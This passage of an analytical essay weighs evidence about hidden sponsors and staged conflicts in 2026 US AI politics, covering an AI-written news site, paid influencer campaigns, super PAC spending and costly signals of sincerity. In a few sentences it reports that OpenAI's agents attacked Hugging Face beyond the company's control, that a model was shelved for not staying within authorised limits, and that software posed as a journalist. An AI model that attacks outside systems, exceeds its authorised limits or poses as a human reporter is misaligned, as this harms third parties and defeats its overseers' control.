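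Together these facts make it likely that Novus had something to do with Acutus. The overlap in subjects is the weakest evidence, because a PR firm with many clients will match many news stories by chance. Johnston could easily have checked how unusual the match was by comparing the site with the client lists of other New England firms, but did not.

Novus also listed Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, is one of the two leaders of Leading the Future. About 15 percent of the Acutus articles covered AI, and those tended to criticise Anthropic, state regulation and safety campaigners, much as Leading the Future's allies did. But the client list doesn't show what Targeted Victory bought. Targeted Victory has other customers and could have hired Novus for work unrelated to AI.

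A chain like this is weaker than any of its links. Suppose a cautious reader thought it 90 percent likely that Novus was behind the site. If it was, she thought it 40 percent likely that Targeted Victory had commissioned the AI stories, and if it had, 70 percent likely that it did so for Leading the Future. The whole chain would then have a probability of:

$$0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \approx 0.25$$

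Leading the Future's reply changed this estimate. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the group posted that it had not known about Acutus and did not use it. The group added that "a third-party vendor" appeared to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. It thus acknowledged that someone working for it had apparently used Acutus, which connects the two without the intermediate steps in Johnston's chain.

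| Link | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of the articles | Source code and editing records | Documented |
| "Michael Chen" was software | AI-written email, and code for an AI interviewer | Inferred |
| Novus was involved in the site | Hynes's posts, his quotation, overlapping clients | Inferred |
| Targeted Victory was a Novus client | Novus's own website | Documented |
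| Targeted Victory ordered the AI stories | Similar arguments | Guessed |
| A Leading the Future vendor used Acutus | Leading the Future's statement | Admitted |
| Leading the Future knew | Its leaders' ties to Targeted Victory | Guessed, and denied |
| OpenAI paid for it | Greg Brockman's personal donations | Guessed, and OpenAI denies funding the network |

The statement did not identify the vendor. If the vendor was a small subcontractor, Leading the Future's claim of ignorance is believable, because political committees often know little about the tools their subcontractors use. If it was Targeted Victory, the claim is hard to believe, because Moffatt helps run both organizations. An invoice or a subcontract could identify the vendor.

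Johnston's headline called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", which made his last link sound firmer than it was, though he hedged in the text with "If I'm right" and "appears". Outlets that repeated his findings added little evidence. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* mostly retold them but disclosed that Johnston runs an AI safety nonprofit. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* found that Acutus had published nothing new since his article appeared. It also noted that layers of consultants let a funder deny responsibility, so a denial may be honest or may be damage control.

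It is odd that anyone bothered to run a site with so few readers. Johnston noticed that the site's files gave AI crawlers broad permission to read it, so its operators may have hoped that chatbots would repeat its stories. Its interview requests could also be useful to them, because a request can hurt the person it asks about even if nobody reads the article. For an article about John Sherman, a safety advocate with a video business, Acutus reported that it had asked the business's clients whether they would keep working with him.

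### Build American AI's influencers

The marketing agency SM4 offered Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, a place in an influencer campaign, which she described in WIRED in May 2026. An SM4 employee told her that the agency was working for Build American AI. Reporters usually have to reconstruct such campaigns from the outside, but in this case someone working on the campaign identified the client.

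The campaign had two stages, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of the WIRED article. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted on 1 April that the country should invest in American technology to create jobs. She marked the post as an advertisement but did not say who had bought it. When The Insider checked in early May, the post had a new line about a partnership with Build American AI. Investigators should save a copy of a post as soon as they find it, because a later edit can make the original disclosure look more complete than it was.

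In the second stage, agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat to Americans' safety and well-being. In a suggested script, the speaker says she has just learned how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI. She warns that if China succeeds, it could get her and her children's personal data and take American jobs, and she ends by saying she is on America's team.

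The script was written to sound like something the speaker had discovered for herself. That is more misleading than a missing label, since a viewer who knew about the payment would probably doubt the discovery too. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, said the campaign targeted left-of-centre creators with family and lifestyle audiences, while a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about it. The group also called the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded". OpenAI and Palantir told WIRED that they had not funded it. Leading the Future claims the support of leaders at those companies, which does not mean the companies themselves gave money.

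Build American AI had already described its supporters in a flattering way, as more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or at most about $1.20 a name. These people may be real, and many may want America to beat China, but responding to an advertisement takes a few seconds and isn't much evidence of a movement. Transformer pointed out that the other side also uses flattering descriptions, since Public First Action said it was fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

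### Following the tracking links

A larger, more technical investigation in November traced the links in influencers' posts. Influencers who are paid per click need links that record which influencer sent each reader. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that Philip Dowdell of the Midas Project noticed that links in many conservative influencers' posts briefly passed through the same tracking site before opening the promoted article. He found more than 8,000 such posts. Most of these posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did, and more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to take part.

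Dowdell traced the tracking site to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Many of the links added a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the click. Earlier links that WIRED had connected to the firm used the same tracking site, and one influencer who used those links had confirmed to WIRED that they worked with Urban Legend. An archived copy of the firm's web application contained terms for paying creators. The firm declined to comment, but the day after the Midas Project contacted it, influencers' new links began passing through a different site, according to Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it is consistent with Urban Legend controlling the links.

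There is much less evidence about who Urban Legend's clients are. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's AI policy. Schachtel also writes The Dossier, the newsletter that accused safety advocates of astroturfing. Several campaigns helped Nvidia by defending chip sales to China, but this shows only that Nvidia had a motive to pay for them.

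Cybernews opened by saying that AI industry groups had paid all the influencers, which went beyond the evidence. Later in the article, it conceded that there was "no conclusive link" to Nvidia. Dowdell had written only that payment was likely, and had not identified a single client behind everything.

The content of the campaigns is a reason to doubt that they had an undisclosed sponsor. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", a message OpenAI's president had little reason to pay for. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. They don't prove that safety and race advocates share an organiser, because Urban Legend runs campaigns for clients who disagree with each other. Sharing a contractor is little evidence of coordination unless the firm carried private plans from one client to another.

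### Creators who take money from safety groups

Safety groups also pay people to make videos. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described several of these programmes. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views, and another paid video got 1.6 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had got just over 8,000 views in total.

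The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since the previous year. According to its public application form, it planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 TikTok videos at the rate Build American AI's agencies offered. A third programme, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 percent of the content they made in that time to deal with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

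| Programme | How the public knows about the money | What the creator had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's China videos | A journalist who received an offer, and an agency employee | Follow a theme, with a suggested script |
| Urban Legend's campaigns | Tracking links, and one post that named a sponsor | Promote a particular article |
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | ControlAI and Green both acknowledge them | Make a video about AI risk |
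| Future of Life Institute's projects | Its spokesman and its application form | Produce content on AI safety |
| Frame Fellowship | Public event and press coverage | Spend 60 percent of output on AI's effects |

The safety groups were more open about paying. Their leaders gave interviews about it, and Green answered questions about his deal. He said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, which suggests that ControlAI had not bought his opinion. No script comparable to Build American AI's has surfaced from the safety side.

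Someone watching a Frame fellow's video may not know what was disclosed to a reporter, so the test has to be whether the video itself names the funder. An investigator could sample videos from each programme, record whether and where each one names its sponsor, and publish the two disclosure rates side by side. Nobody seems to have done this for both camps.

Money can also affect what creators cover even when the funder gives no instructions. A creator who wants a second grant has a reason to be alarming, but audiences reward alarm too, so creators have a reason to be alarming even if nobody pays them to. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience that one of his videos had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in its title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He based the new title on a detail in Anthropic's research.

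### Fronts alleged on the safety side

The most serious allegation that a group is a front for AI safety advocates concerns Humans First, which opposes data centres and calls itself a conservative social movement. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relays that Fox News saw incorporation records listing staff of the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees, and that NBC News reported the Center had lent it start-up money. Both links are documented or nearly so, and they contradict any claim that Humans First began as a spontaneous conservative movement.

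Townhall has much weaker evidence for its larger claim, that Green Party figures and Democratic activists are "behind" the group. Its main evidence is that Humans First openly listed a Green Party chapter as an organiser of one protest, and that a Green-affiliated candidate organised another. People who run a local protest don't necessarily control the national group. Townhall is also a partisan conservative site, and its article reproduces posts by the pro-administration Innovation Council.

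In April, Humans First announced that Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, would chair it, and that its progressive staff would leave to form a separate organisation. The Dossier said this proved its astroturfing charge, and wrote that staff were now delivering a message drafted by left-wing donors. Its evidence was that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. The link to Humans First is a guess, because a grant to the Center doesn't show that the donor paid Humans First or wrote its message.

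In The New Republic, Virginia Heffernan offered the kinder interpretation that safety activists had fostered the group to reach conservatives and then handed it over to them. In The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, Schachtel replied that nobody can hand over a movement that grew by itself. He is right about how Humans First began. He also asserts that the founders still control it, which is a separate question. Whether they do depends on who pays the staff, who can dismiss Kremer, and what happens if she takes a position the Center dislikes. The loan matters too, because a lender can put pressure on a borrower who can't repay.

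Safety critics have also looked for a sponsor behind Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, reported that as his warning spread, Coxon denied having outside help even though a PR firm was involved. RedState, which published the article, belongs to the same conservative media company as Townhall. A false denial would damage Coxon's credibility, but it would not show who hired the firm or when. Coxon hiring it himself after reporters began calling would be very different from a safety group hiring it before he resigned.

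Obsolete dismissed such theories because no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day. That is a good reason to doubt that publicists manufactured the whole reaction, but not to doubt that they helped. A good publicist can help a message start spreading, and millions of people may then share it for their own reasons.

Sayer Ji's charge against ControlAI is similar to the one against OpenAI's children's coalition. He found that the press materials for the British and American superintelligence bills did not mention that ControlAI had helped write or advised on them. But TIME and Wired reported ControlAI's role on 8 and 9 September, within a day of the British bill and less than a week after Sanders announced the American one. Ji later added that the British bill's sponsor, Alex Sobel, had thanked the group in the House of Commons. In both cases, anyone who looked could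 soon learn who the sponsor or drafter was, but someone who read only the promotional material could not. The coalition's omission did more harm because the coalition was asking people to lend it their names.

### Accounts that may impersonate safety advocates

All the sponsors traced so far are on the same side as the people they paid. The two X accounts that Lorenz and Johnston investigated in June may be an exception. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked safety advocates. The other, "Jonathan Doomer", was supposedly run by an AI sceptic who had quit his job to warn the world. If race advocates secretly ran the second account, they were impersonating their opponents.

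Part of the evidence is timing. According to Lorenz and Johnston, "Doomers are dumb" began as an ordinary meme page in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed incorporation papers. In October, around the time the nonprofit started campaigning publicly, the account switched to posting constantly about AI and arguing with Jonathan Doomer, who started posting about AI the same day.

The ten-day gap is weak evidence. An account created on a random day of the year has about a 2.7 percent chance of falling in any particular ten-day period, so an investigator who checks 40 hostile accounts should expect about one to do so by chance. The shared starting day in October is more interesting because the two accounts then spent their time quarrelling with each other. This makes it more likely that one person runs both accounts or that two people arranged the quarrel privately, but it doesn't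 show whether anyone paid them, since two friends could have invented the feud as a joke.

Jonathan Doomer's posts were often violent or ridiculous. Obsolete describes one in which the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It appeared two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. In another, the account boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. Some readers would have recognised a parody. The rifle post is harder to dismiss as a joke, because people associated with Leading the Future, and Lehane at OpenAI, blamed safety advocates' rhetoric for violence against Altman. If a contractor for the same network ran the account, the network was helping to produce the kind of rhetoric its allies condemned.

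The link between the accounts and Build American AI is still unconfirmed. Lorenz and Johnston inferred it, and Johnston has been in a public fight with the network. An admission, a payment to the operator or login records connecting the accounts to a contractor would raise the claim's grade. Ordinary reporters can't get login records from X, though a court might.

Other anonymous accounts are even harder to trace. Obsolete reports that Johnston also found bot accounts with sexual profiles, all named Melanie, boosting posts from groups connected to Leading the Future. The boosts don't show who, if anyone, paid for them, because anyone can buy fake engagement for someone else's posts, and bots sometimes promote random accounts to look human.

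If Lorenz and Johnston are right about both accounts, one operator played both a race advocate and a safety advocate. This would be the kind of staged quarrel that believers in a secret pact describe, but no real safety group would have taken part.

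## Checking what each side gives up for its position

What people give up for a position helps to show whether they believe in it. It can also show whether two groups that call themselves opponents are really trying to beat each other. Two anonymous accounts can stage a quarrel for almost nothing, but the two AI election networks spent more than $23 million fighting over one seat in Congress, which is much harder to explain as staged.

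### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A frightened researcher and a salesman feigning fear can both warn that AI might kill everyone, so a listener can't tell them apart by the warning alone. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice someone who didn't hold the professed belief wouldn't make. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which showed that a degree could identify able workers even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as less able people found it harder to earn.

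Suppose an act costs $c$, and anyone who performs it gains $g$ from being believed, perhaps in sales, favourable laws or praise. A sincere believer also values the act or its results at $b$. A pretender will act only if $g$ is greater than $c$, and a believer will act if $g + b$ is greater than $c$. The act therefore separates the two when:

$$g < c < g + b$$

To distinguish sincere advocates from pretenders, a sacrifice must be larger than what a pretender would gain, but not so large that sincere advocates also refuse to make it. Plenty of sincere people can't afford to leave a well-paid job, so staying in one is only weak evidence that someone is lying.

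Political gifts show how much depends on what the donor owns. A gift pays for itself if it raises the value of the donor's stake by at least the size of the gift. The investor and the employee in this table are invented:

| Donor | Gift | Stake | Rise in value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | The whole company, worth $380 billion in early 2026 | 0.01 percent |
| An investor | $50 million | $10 billion in AI companies | 0.5 percent |
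| An employee | $1 million | $20 million in shares | 5 percent |

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are therefore too small, relative to the company, to show that it believes what it says. The same is true of Andreessen Horowitz's gifts to Leading the Future if the firm's AI holdings are close to the invented investor's in size. The invented employee's gift, however, would be a very poor investment. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists real gifts of about that size, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, both on Anthropic's technical staff. These gifts are better evidence of conviction than the company's, unless the donors own far more stock than the invented employee does.

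### Where the two networks met

Public First's super PACs reported spending in 14 House and Senate races, according to the candidate lists in Transformer's tracker and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Leading the Future's reported spending in 50, according to Citation Needed. The filings show the two networks meeting in three:

| What the networks did | Races | Where |
|---|---|---|
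| Fought over the same candidate | 1 | New York's 12th district |
| Backed candidates who later faced each other | 1 | Florida's 25th district |
| Backed the same candidate | 1 | Oklahoma Senate |
| Only Public First spent | Up to 11 | Texas, Colorado, Nebraska and elsewhere |
| Only Leading the Future spent | Up to 47 | South Carolina, Illinois and elsewhere |

The last two figures are upper limits. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned log of filings, shows no spending by Leading the Future up to 22 June in Public First's other 11 races. But the network later spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and some of it could have gone to a candidate Public First had already helped.

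There is little evidence that the networks divided the map between them, as a cartel divides its markets. They met in three races, which is unremarkable if each chose its races at random. With about 470 House and Senate contests to choose from, the expected number of shared races would be 50 × 14 / 470, or about 1.5. If only 150 races were worth entering, it would be 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.7. In Texas, where Leading the Future had entered four of the 38 districts by April and Public First three, they shared no races, but random choices would have produced that result 71 percent of the time.

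Public First and Leading the Future fought indirectly in the Florida race. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer and $740,265 attacking his rival, Daniel Franzese. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 in the primaries on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

In Oklahoma, both networks supported Kevin Hern for Senate. President Trump had endorsed him, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* called him the frontrunner. Public First reported spending $808,341 for him in May. American Mission (2026), Leading the Future's Republican arm, reported about $220,600 in a single filing in June, and Transformer puts its total for him at $473,518. Secret partners would have had little reason to both spend money on a likely winner,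 so the simpler explanation is that each network wanted him to be grateful to it once he was a senator.

On 7 March, Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, amended its reports of $1 million in spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, changing every item to zero. The log lists no reason. A cancelled advertising order or a reporting mistake is a more likely explanation than a truce with Leading the Future, which was supporting Jackson. If the networks had traded concessions, Leading the Future should have cut back somewhere too, but within nine days it had spent another $278,000 supporting Jackson and about $390,000 more attacking Alex Bores in New York.

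Counting only these filings also understates how often the camps fought. UA.News reports in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. He is therefore missing from the candidate lists of Public First's own super PACs. Guardrails Alliance, the smaller super PAC backed by technology workers, opposed three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported and who all lost: Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jimmy Gomez in California.

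### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first official target. Joe Lonsdale, one of its donors, accused him of trying to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, reported its first spending against him in December 2025.

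By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores and Public First had spent $602,208 supporting him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes the polls that each network then released. Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20 percent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's poll had Bores on 11 percent, 12 points behind Jack Schlossberg, and Lasher on 6 percent. Each network had an obvious reason to publish a poll that helped its side, and prediction markets already favoured Lasher.

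Think Big reported another $2.13 million in attack spending in a single filing on 3 June, which brought its total to $6.3 million against Public First's $3.5 million. Public First's total reached $10.8 million the day before the 23 June primary, and final filings put it at $15.03 million, more than four times its total at the start of the month. Leading the Future finished at about $8.2 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores came second to Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, probably because trackers in October still showed only $13.2 million for Bores.

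The networks put about 36 percent of all their reported candidate spending into this one race, and Public First alone put in 57 percent of its own. A staged fight would not have needed that much money. The networks could have convinced the public that they were enemies with a few press releases and a million dollars each, and by June they didn't need another $11 million to do it. Both also suffered real losses. Public First's best-known candidate lost. Leading the Future beat him but lost the Brockmans' planned second $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested, and the seat still went to another supporter of AI safety.

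The $23 million in spending is strong evidence that the two networks were trying to defeat each other. It is much weaker evidence that either was sincere about AI, because two companies fighting only for commercial advantage might also spend that much.

### What the money won in November

By the number of winners, Leading the Future did much better in November:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
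|---|---|---|
| Backed candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Some who won | Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Valerie Foushee | Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta, Ben McAdams |
| Some who lost | Scott Singer, Rhett Marques | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

Counting dollars instead of candidates reverses the order and puts Public First's side ahead. According to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, Leading the Future's side had spent $6.8 million in general elections with a declared winner as of 11 November, and 69 percent of that money supported the winning side. Public First's side had spent only $1.1 million in such elections, and 77 percent of it supported the winning side. The 69 percent excludes Building the Future, a super PAC that joined Leading the Future's network late and spent $2.5 million on a losing Senate candidate. Including it lowers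 the figure to about 50 percent.

That candidate was Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on her, more than on anyone except Bores, and that her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower total of nearly $4.1 million.

Safe seats explain most of the difference between the two counts. Donating to a candidate who is bound to win may buy access, but the donor risks little, so the donation is weak evidence of the donor's convictions. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending in those races is stronger evidence. Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican congressman whom Rutinel unseated in Colorado,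 and White pointed out that the other AI super PACs probably did not see Rutinel's victory as shared.

Backing winning candidates did not guarantee influence either. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose, according to NDTV Profit. McAdams, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. By then two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician risked little by calling for safeguards. A candidate who had called for them earlier, when Leading the Future was choosing whom to oppose, had taken a larger risk.

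### Is safety talk a bid for protective rules?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the campaign-finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It treats all these donors, in both camps, as interested parties trying to choose their own rules.

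Suppose complying with a law costs every covered company $5 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, 1 percent for a company earning $500 million, and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. If a large company wants regulation to protect it from smaller competitors, as charged, it should ask for rules with high fixed costs that apply to everyone and resist exemptions for small firms.

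SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, does roughly the opposite. Its requirement to publish safety plans applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic would bear the cost of complying and the start-up in the example would not. Meta also set aside $65 million for state politics, partly to fight state AI laws, which doesn't fit well with the theory that these laws protect incumbents.

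Some narrower versions of the charge remain plausible. A company that has just crossed the $500 million line bears a heavier burden, relative to its income, than Anthropic does. The duty to report incidents has no revenue threshold, although a firm that can afford a training run large enough to be covered can probably afford the paperwork. A modest law may also lead to a licensing system that would keep newcomers out. Anyone who argues this should say which later proposal would confirm it. The best evidence so far points the other way, since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in 2023.

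Anthropic's other proposals differ in how well they fit the charge:

| What Anthropic wants | Who would pay most | Fit with self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety plans | Large developers, including Anthropic | Poor |
| Outside evaluators | Every leading laboratory, including Anthropic | Poor, unless Anthropic is already better prepared |
| Tighter chip export controls | Nvidia and Chinese developers | Good |
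| A crackdown on distillation | Companies that copy others' models | Good |
| An agreed slowdown | Every laboratory, but those behind lose the chance to catch up | Good if Anthropic is ahead |

Sacks's theory is therefore weakest on the state laws he complains about and strongest on chip sales to China, which the administration he advised approved and Anthropic wants to stop. A rule that would profit Anthropic may still be a good one, and the company's leaders may sincerely want it. But their support can't prove their sincerity, because leaders who only pretended to care about safety would support the rule too.

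Race advocates do worse on the same test. Cancelling state AI laws would save money for Andreessen Horowitz's companies and for OpenAI, so Leading the Future's donors would want that whether or not they cared about China.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics also say that talk of catastrophe is advertising. Brian Merchant made one of the best-known versions of this argument in his Los Angeles Times column in 2023. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but calls them frightening.

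If warnings about AI are advertising, they should come mostly from people with something to sell. Many do, but MIRI and ControlAI sell no AI models and want to ban the most ambitious ones. The advertising claim can be true only of the companies, and of campaigners when they repeat what the companies say.

Advertisers should also drop a message when it hurts them more than it helps. By November, the public's fear and dislike of AI had become a serious problem for companies that need new data centres and friendly politicians. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Leading the Future had planned for this with advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. People with a great deal to gain from selling AI apparently didn't think that talking about its power would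 help them with voters.

Merchant's side can reasonably answer that voters are not the most important customers, and that a warning that makes voters nervous may impress a bank buying software. Much of the anger at data centres also comes from concerns about jobs and electricity bills, not from executives' talk of extinction.

OpenAI's openness about its agents' attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for the theory. The story made the agents look powerful, but it also showed that OpenAI had lost control of them, which few customers want to hear. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI disclosed the attack because hiding it would have turned its own researchers against the company. If so, the disclosure wasn't meant as advertising, but OpenAI didn't sacrifice much by making it either.

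People who leave AI companies keep giving the same warnings when they no longer have a product to promote. Marketing doesn't explain this, though it may well explain the tone of some product launches.

### Resignations, pauses and a dropped promise

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said his warning was "not a marketing stunt." Anyone can say that, but leaving cost him money. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, two months before the company's stock-market debut. He also gained an enormous audience, which someone faking a warning might want. But few people could have expected 100 million views, and he had to give up the shares before he knew whether anyone would listen.

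A sacrifice should be measured by what the person expected to lose when they made it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but his refusal is still good evidence of what he believed, because he didn't know then that he would keep the shares.

Signing the July letter on preparing for a slowdown cost OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees much less, since both companies endorsed it too.

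Companies have made sacrifices too, but with mixed motives. OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks in the summer. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI probably lost revenue and part of its lead through both decisions. But its agents had just attacked another company, and any firm would then worry about lawsuits, regulators and departing staff. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was nonsense might have made the same choices. A pause before any public accident would be stronger evidence that a company takes that risk seriously.

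Anthropic lost government business in February 2026, when the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This is evidence that Anthropic will give up business to keep some of its promises. But the dispute was about how the government could use existing models, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would slow the development of new ones.

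The company moved the other way on that question in the same month. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it dropped the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This is the best evidence for people who think Anthropic gives up little for its safety talk. The old promise required little of the company while its models were weak, and the company dropped it as they became dangerous enough for the promise to matter. Anthropic's defenders can reply that pausing alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, so a sincere believer might abandon the promise and push for an agreement that bound everyone. Anthropic did later call for a coordinated way to pause. But a company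 also gives up little by calling for an agreement, and Anthropic released a new frontier model the same month that Amodei published his essay on pacing. Anthropic would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting terms that hurt it, such as a delay when it was about to overtake a rival.

Some of these sacrifices may be investments in reputation. Anthropic lost contracts by refusing the Pentagon, but the refusal also appealed to customers and recruits who dislike military surveillance. An investigator can subtract the likely gain in reputation and ask whether the remaining sacrifice is still more than someone faking the position would make. The discount should be largest for public acts that a company can easily reverse, and smaller for a sacrifice that becomes known only through a leak, because it wasn't made for an audience.

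### What race advocates pay to beat China

Selling advanced chips to China earns American companies money now and may strengthen America's main rival later. A race advocate who puts winning first should be willing to give up some of those sales.

Representative Brian Mast passes this test better than most. His AI OVERWATCH Act threatened chip sales that President Trump, a fellow Republican, had approved. Opposing Trump can end a Republican's career, so Mast took a real risk, although a reputation for toughness on China also helps a politician.

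Anthropic has also made sacrifices for its position. Amodei said in February that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure is the company's own, and the cutoff also benefits Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese rivals to copy its models. Anthropic also campaigns against Nvidia's sales to China, even though Nvidia makes chips Anthropic needs and agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it.

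The Trump administration supports the sales, and Sacks has argued that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This strategy is coherent, so supporting the sales doesn't prove that the administration is insincere about the race. But the policy requires the American chip industry to give up very little. Officials could make their position more credible by saying what would lead them to stop the sales, such as evidence that Chinese laboratories were using the chips to close the gap while still developing replacements.

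Leading the Future says it wants to beat China, but it has taken no clear position on chip exports, an issue where beating China would cost its allies money. Its donors have spent about $76 million and drawn a good deal of bad publicity, but mostly in support of rules that would help their own companies. Their support for policies that hurt those companies, such as expensive security rules to stop foreign spies from stealing American models, would be stronger evidence that they want to beat China.

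Two of the network's best-known donors, Greg Brockman and Ron Conway, backed away once they had to give up more for the position. Donors with a shallow commitment would be expected to do this, but Brockman had already given $25 million with his wife, and a sincere race advocate might also decide that losing OpenAI's researchers would help China more than another round of advertisements would hinder it. Sam Altman gave a more practical reason for doubt in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. If the public still dislikes AI then, its donors will have to decide again how much they are willing to give up for the cause.

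## Using internal records and judging their absence

A private record can show directly that two groups have an agreement, while shared donors, matching phrases and expensive fights can only suggest whether they do. This is because people who coordinate have to tell each other what they will do, and they may put it in a contract, in messages, or in a conversation that someone later describes under oath.

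A contract is the clearest internal evidence of coordination, because it sets out what each side owes the other. Messages written at the time are nearly as good, because the writers usually didn't expect outsiders to read them. Testimony comes later, from people who may want to protect themselves, but witnesses under oath face questions from opposing lawyers and risk prosecution if they lie. Private records can also clear people. If Leading the Future's staff told one another that they were afraid of losing to Public First, they were probably not staging the fight, because they had no outsiders to deceive in those conversations.

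Whoever releases a record usually chooses which part to release, and a partial quotation can mislead, as one did in *Twombly*. An investigator should therefore ask for the whole email thread and find out who supplied it and why.

### How private records become public

Lawsuits produce the most internal records. In federal court, each side can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) restated this standard in a separate suit by Elon Musk's companies. A party can also subpoena outsiders, but it must take reasonable steps to spare them undue burden, and a judge can quash (cancel) a subpoena that is too burdensome.

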